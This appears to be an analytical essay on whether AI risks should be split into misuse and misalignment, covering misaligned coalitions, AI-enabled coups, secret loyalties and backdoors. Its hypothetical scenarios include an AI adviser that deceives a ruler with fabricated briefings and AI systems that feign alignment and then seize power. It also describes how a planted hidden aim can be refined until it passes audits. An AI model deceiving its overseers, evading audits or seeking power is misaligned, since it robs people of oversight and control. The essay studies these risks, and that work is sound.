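Grace's example refutes the assumption that an outcome must be either misuse or misalignment but not both. It undermines the concepts themselves less, since she applies both when she says that the outcome needed Bob to be a misuser and the AI to be misaligned. "Misuse" fits Bob only loosely on her own definition, because he doesn't want a worthless future. He wants a good business and cares little about what happens in several hundred years. The case also passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural causes, because Bob's refusal would probably have changed nothing as long as other owners kept buying.

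The indifferent worker in the proxy scenario closely resembles Bob. Most frameworks have trouble classifying this worker, but in Grace's account he is an ordinary party to a bargain, as is an accomplice who takes a share. The deceived courier is not, because he agreed to an errand and never chose the outcome.

The ambitious ruler also fits, provided he suspects that his adviser has aims of its own and keeps it because it helps him stay in power. The ruler who had no plan to stay is harder to describe this way, because both parties to Grace's bargain already want something when it begins, and this ruler's wish to stay came from his adviser.

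### Misaligned coalitions

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposed giving up the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In a short talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, he said that the other speakers disagreed on whether there were three or four types of AI risk, but that they all included these two.

Ngo's argument starts from the shift in AI systems from tools to agents. While AI systems are tools, it makes sense to ask what people use them for. Once they are agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. An AI carrying out a bad instruction will then behave much like an AI pursuing a bad aim of its own. The two cases differ in how they began, but Ngo doubts that risks should be classified mainly by that difference. The 2025 espionage campaign, in which Claude did most of the tactical work, was already a partial example of this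 kind of misuse.

He expects the objection that researchers need the distinction for technical work. He answers that anyone who tries hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the work needed to address misalignment, and gives several pairs of problems as examples.

| Problem with a misaligned AI | Counterpart in misuse | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| An AI behaves badly in use | A user asks for harmful things | Developers can watch for both with much of the same monitoring equipment |
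| An AI behaves well and then switches to a different policy | Someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular cue | Some set of inputs makes the system's behaviour change radically |
| AI systems pass hidden messages to one another | A user jailbreaks a model, meaning he words a request so that it gets past the safeguards | An input leads an AI to do something bad |

Ngo argues that, for governance, who is involved matters more than whether a case is misuse or misalignment. He thinks most of the worst biological weapons probably come from states, although people usually discuss them as a danger from terrorists who get hold of a freely published model. A state will have the AI it needs whether or not anyone publishes one, so publishing models might help defence more than attack, and the usual advice against publishing them could be the wrong way round. The problem a misaligned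 AI poses also depends on who is involved. A misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a company has deployed to a million people, and both differ from one that a major military uses throughout its forces.

He would therefore replace both terms with "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems trying to "grab power in illegitimate ways". Terrorist groups and law-breaking companies are examples. He says the people working against such a group usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge, and perhaps nobody knows. Ngo admits that he has no clear classification of coalitions, but notes that they range from small to large. People who fear small coalitions worry that AI will spread too widely, while those who fear large ones worry that control over it will become too concentrated. He hoped that a common frame would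 keep AI safety from dividing into two political camps over these concerns.

Security researchers have since moved somewhat closer to Ngo's position. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list misaligned AI agents among the parties that might secretly tamper with an AI model, alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorist organisations. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares a model that pursues goals its organisation did not intend with a human insider who does the same. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, comes closest to Ngo because it allows that whoever corrupts a model's training data could be an outsider, an employee, a misaligned AI "or a combination of these".

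#### The coalition in the two scenarios

An AI and its willing accomplices are a good example of a misaligned coalition if the AI seeks power. If the AI only wants money for a harmless-looking purpose, the definition may not cover the group.

The deceived courier is a harder case because he is not trying to grab anything. Either he is outside the coalition, which then consists of one AI and a hundred people it has fooled, or he belongs to it without knowing. The question hardly matters to investigators trying to stop the next errand, so Ngo's advice to leave it open serves them well, but it starts to matter when they arrest someone.

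The definition is harder to apply to a ruler who acts lawfully, because it depends on the word "illegitimate". Suppose the constitution allows the government to postpone elections in an emergency, parliament votes to do so, and the highest court approves. Every step is legal, but the adviser largely fabricated the emergency in briefings. The definition may apply if deception can make a legal act illegitimate, but not if legality is enough to make the act legitimate. Ngo doesn't define the word in his talk, and the people with authority to interpret it might include judges the adviser recommended.

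The ruler who had no plan to stay also believes that he is keeping order. Calling him part of a coalition attempting to seize power describes his actions but not how he understands them. And if there was no drift, and he just left more to his adviser each year, then nobody is attempting to seize power and there is no coalition.

Ngo's advice not to ask who is in charge works while the elections can still be saved. Whether the ruler or his AI adviser had the idea of postponing them, the opposition needs independent information about the supposed unrest and officials who can refuse an order. The advice is less useful afterwards, because the remedy depends on whose aim it was. A ruler who had the ambition himself will still have it without the adviser, but if the aim was the adviser's, removing the ruler doesn't help when his successor keeps using the same adviser.

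### The reply from safeguards

The best reply to Ngo is that bad users and bad AI systems call for different safeguards, which is why Google DeepMind sorts risks as it does. A commenter called zeshen had made a similar point to Krueger, using guns as an example. If an actor fires a real gun that he took for a prop, the remedy is a better safety routine on set. School shootings call for laws and security, and wars call for better relations between countries. Blaming the gun can be misleading in all these cases, but they still need different remedies. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike a gun. He said the split might be useful in some limited contexts, but he could not recall it helping in anything he had read.

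Ngo's pairs don't fully answer this reply, because they are mostly about detecting a problem. A company's response after detection differs more between misuse and misalignment, since measures against a bad user do little about a bad model. For example, closing the honest ruler's account would cut him off from his misaligned adviser, but the company would still be supplying the same adviser to everyone else.

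### Coups and takeovers

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) drew a parallel between AI takeover and AI-enabled coups, much like Ngo's, but treated them as separate dangers. Both begin when humanity develops superhuman AI. In an AI takeover, a misaligned, power-seeking AI seizes power for itself, while in an AI-enabled coup, the AI seizes power for a small group that controls it.

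Forethought's full report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), gives three reasons why AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking would make coups easier. First, even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse his orders, but AI could replace them with a workforce loyal to one person. Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties. Finally, a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems, whose advice would help them plan a coup.

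One of the report's invented stories is close to the ruler scenario. An official named Reeves runs a government project to build superintelligent AI and fears that the Pentagon will turn it into a weapon. His AI adviser, which only he can consult, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He gives the order, each generation of AI passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually military robots surround the White House on his command. Forethought presents this as a human coup but doesn't explain why the adviser suggested it. If the adviser's aims had drifted, Reeves would be like the ruler who got the idea from his briefings, even though the events would be the same.

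#### Secret loyalties

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular party's interests without disclosing this. The loyalty can be narrow, where one agreed cue triggers one planned action, or broad, where the model judges for itself when to act and what to do.

Whether such a system is misused or misaligned depends on whose wishes count. The system is aligned with the chief executive who planted the loyalty, and he is misusing it, but for the army that buys it and for the public, it is misaligned because it pursues an aim they never gave it. Definitions that refer to the developer's intent don't resolve this, because the executive and the company he has deceived could each claim to be the developer.

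The ruler's AI adviser might come to favour him because it learned what he liked to hear. That would not be a secret loyalty, since nobody caused it on purpose, even if the adviser drafted the same orders as one that one of the ruler's agents had tampered with.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that audits that look only at a model's outputs miss them. It also reports that one widely used model consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior is much weaker than a plan to seize power, and it doesn't establish that anyone intended it.

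Work on this subject also tests one of Ngo's pairs. He likened an AI that turns on its developers to one with a backdoor. The two may behave the same way, but their causes differ in ways that matter to an auditor. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a person who plants a hidden aim can find out which tests the auditors use and keep refining the model until it passes them. That person can also do part of the work on computers that the company never sees. When an aim arises by accident in training, no such person is involved, so a clean audit is better evidence that the model has no hidden aim. However, Kwon and colleagues note that a secret loyalty serves somebody in particular, which gives defenders something to look for. An auditor could compare how the adviser writes about the ruler with how it writes about his rivals. An accidental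 aim may not favour anyone, so this comparison could miss it.

#### A coup that lets the AI in

The two dangers can also occur in sequence. Forethought's report on coups notes that people might attempt a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be aligned. The coup might succeed at first, but the systems could then seize power themselves. If the misalignment were obvious, the plotters would be less likely to rely on the systems.

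In the discussion of the report, Lukas Finnveden explained why a coup attempt would make it easier for an AI to pursue plans of its own. The plotter has to trust his AI to take power for him. Because most people oppose what he is doing, he can't easily have people watch over the AI who might notice those plans.

Finnveden also suggested, more hopefully, that if an AI took over a country and then handed power to the person who had asked for it, alignment would seem to be working. Another participant was not persuaded, because people who had helped a misaligned AI seize a country might remain useful to it for some time. Finnveden conceded that this was partly a matter of definition. He imagined AI systems that were practically certain to prevail but kept a human leader for the moment because he was convenient in international politics. The leader would believe he was in charge, and it is unclear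 whether this would count as a human takeover or an AI takeover.

This is the ruler scenario on a larger scale, and it shows why the ruler's staying in office is poor evidence that his adviser serves him. Finnveden thought the choice of word made no practical difference to how much a human takeover would reduce the chance of an eventual AI takeover. But he saw a reason to track both kinds of takeover, because someone who thinks a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover has to check that a measure against coups doesn't make AI takeover more likely. He expected the effect to vary by measure. If fear of coups led a government to require more audits of AI systems, for instance, that would help against both.

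### When better alignment helps the misuser

The strongest reason to keep misuse and misalignment separate is that some measures may reduce one danger and increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that several common alignment methods probably reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse. People can't carry out a long, complicated plan with an AI that ignores them. Training that makes the AI predictable and responsive to instructions removes this obstacle for everyone who can instruct it, including people who want to cause harm.

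One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. A person planning an attack also wants a helpful and honest assistant, so only the training for harmlessness hinders them, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Another method is representation engineering, in which researchers insert a pattern of internal activity associated with a trait, such as honesty, into a model. The same technique can make the model less honest.

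How much a method helps a misuser depends on who can apply it. Anyone who can talk to a model can try a jailbreak. Retraining a model with feedback requires permission to adjust it, and representation engineering requires access to its internal workings, which for now usually only its designer has. When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone has that access.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment, and think dynamic alignment carries more risk of misuse. An AI is statically aligned with a group of people if its goals match their current goals, and dynamically aligned if its goals continue to match when theirs change. The ruler scenario suggests why dynamic alignment is riskier. An adviser that adapts to the ruler's wishes will help him run a government and later help him abolish elections. One whose goals stayed fixed on lawful government might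 refuse, or at least be of little help. But an adviser with fixed goals would also cause trouble if voters chose a government with different policies, because its goals would no longer match the government's.

Corrigibility raises a similar difficulty. A corrigible AI lets people correct it, which many safety researchers want because they expect to make mistakes. But people can also "correct" such an AI towards a harmful goal. The company that built the adviser would need corrigibility to repair the drift, but an ambitious ruler with access to the system could use it to make the adviser help with his wrongdoing.

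Reducing the risk of misalignment need not increase the risk of misuse. In principle, people could align an AI with the interests of everyone it might affect, so that it would not harm one person on another's behalf. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not obedient enough to serve a dictator. Conversely, a system might follow instructions well enough to commit one terrible act and still be liable to turn against everyone later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion about current methods speculative, and they examined only a few methods. Their conclusion also depends on what counts as alignment, because training a model to refuse harmful requests is an alignment method by most accounts and is meant to prevent misuse.

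They find much less conflict among social measures. Slowing the race between developers should reduce both dangers, as should clear liability, checks on customers and outside risk assessments before release. Publishing model weights is an exception. It gives independent researchers more to study and keeps power from concentrating among a few actors, but it also enables more people to do harm and makes it harder to ensure that everyone deploys the model safely.

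The conflict that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe weakens Ngo's argument less than it might seem to, because it comes mostly from training AI systems, while his examples concern monitoring them. A company could have one team monitor both users and models, but it would still have to ask whom each new training method makes the AI obey. An update that removed the drift from the ruler's AI adviser would protect the voters if he had never meant to stay in power, but if he had, it would give him an assistant that no longer worked against him. In either case, it would be useful to have someone outside his office compare the briefings with the reports behind them.
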